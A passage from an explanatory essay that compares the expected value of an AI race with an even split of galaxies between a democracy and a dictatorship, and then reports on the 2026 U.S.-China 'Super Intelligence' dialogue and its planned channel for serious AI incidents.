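even split: 50 × 1 + 50 × 0.2 = 60

The race ends with either 100 units or 20, while the split always gives 60. Sharing removes the uncertainty but leaves the average unchanged. This is also true if the dictatorship does harm, since at −1 unit per galaxy both options average zero. An impartial person who adds up value this way therefore has no reason to favour an even split, or to reject it because half goes to the dictatorship.

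The reply is much weaker when the democracy is ahead. If it has an 80% chance of winning, the race averages 84 units, while an even split still gives 60. The dictatorship would get 20 galaxies on average by racing but a guaranteed 50 from the split. Only dividing the galaxies in proportion to each side's chance of winning, here 80–20, leaves the average unchanged. People who think that American rule would be much better than Chinese rule and that the United States is very likely to win therefore have a real moral objection to an even split.

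An impartial case for sharing needs some further benefit, such as a lower risk of catastrophe or a trade between the two sides. The table shows how much each could add.

| Case | Race, on average | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds, no other effects | 60 | 60 |
| The democracy has an 80% chance of winning | 84 | 60 |
| Even odds; catastrophe risk is 20% with a race and 5% with a deal | 48 | 57 |
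| Even odds; the democracy gives up 5 of its galaxies for better treatment of the dictatorship's subjects | 60 | 72.5 |

In the last case, the dictatorship accepts rules that raise the value of each of its galaxies from 0.2 to 0.5. The democracy keeps 45 galaxies and the dictatorship has 55, for a total of 45 + 27.5 = 72.5 units. A dictatorship that had won the race would have no reason to make this trade, because it would already own everything. The trade also depends on enforcement, since the democracy would need to know that the dictatorship's subjects were better off.

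Diminishing value could be another reason to share. If the moral value of the future is the square root of the units it contains, the race is worth 7.24 on average and the split is worth 7.75. But this argument fails on the views MacAskill describes in which the first bad things matter most.

### Where the talks between the United States and China stand

Official talks are far less ambitious than any of these proposals. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not mean that the two governments have agreed to discuss systems that surpass people. The dialogue covers both risks and benefits,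 and its next meeting was due by November, when China had planned to host the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen.

The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for serious AI incidents, which some compare to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

The terms Berkowitz reports include no promise to share technology, income or control, and no limit on how fast either country develops AI. Negotiators could cite the word "benefits" to raise the subject of sharing, but Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. A working incident channel could still be one of the small, reversible steps that *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends, especially if both sides used it to report accidents they could have kept secret.
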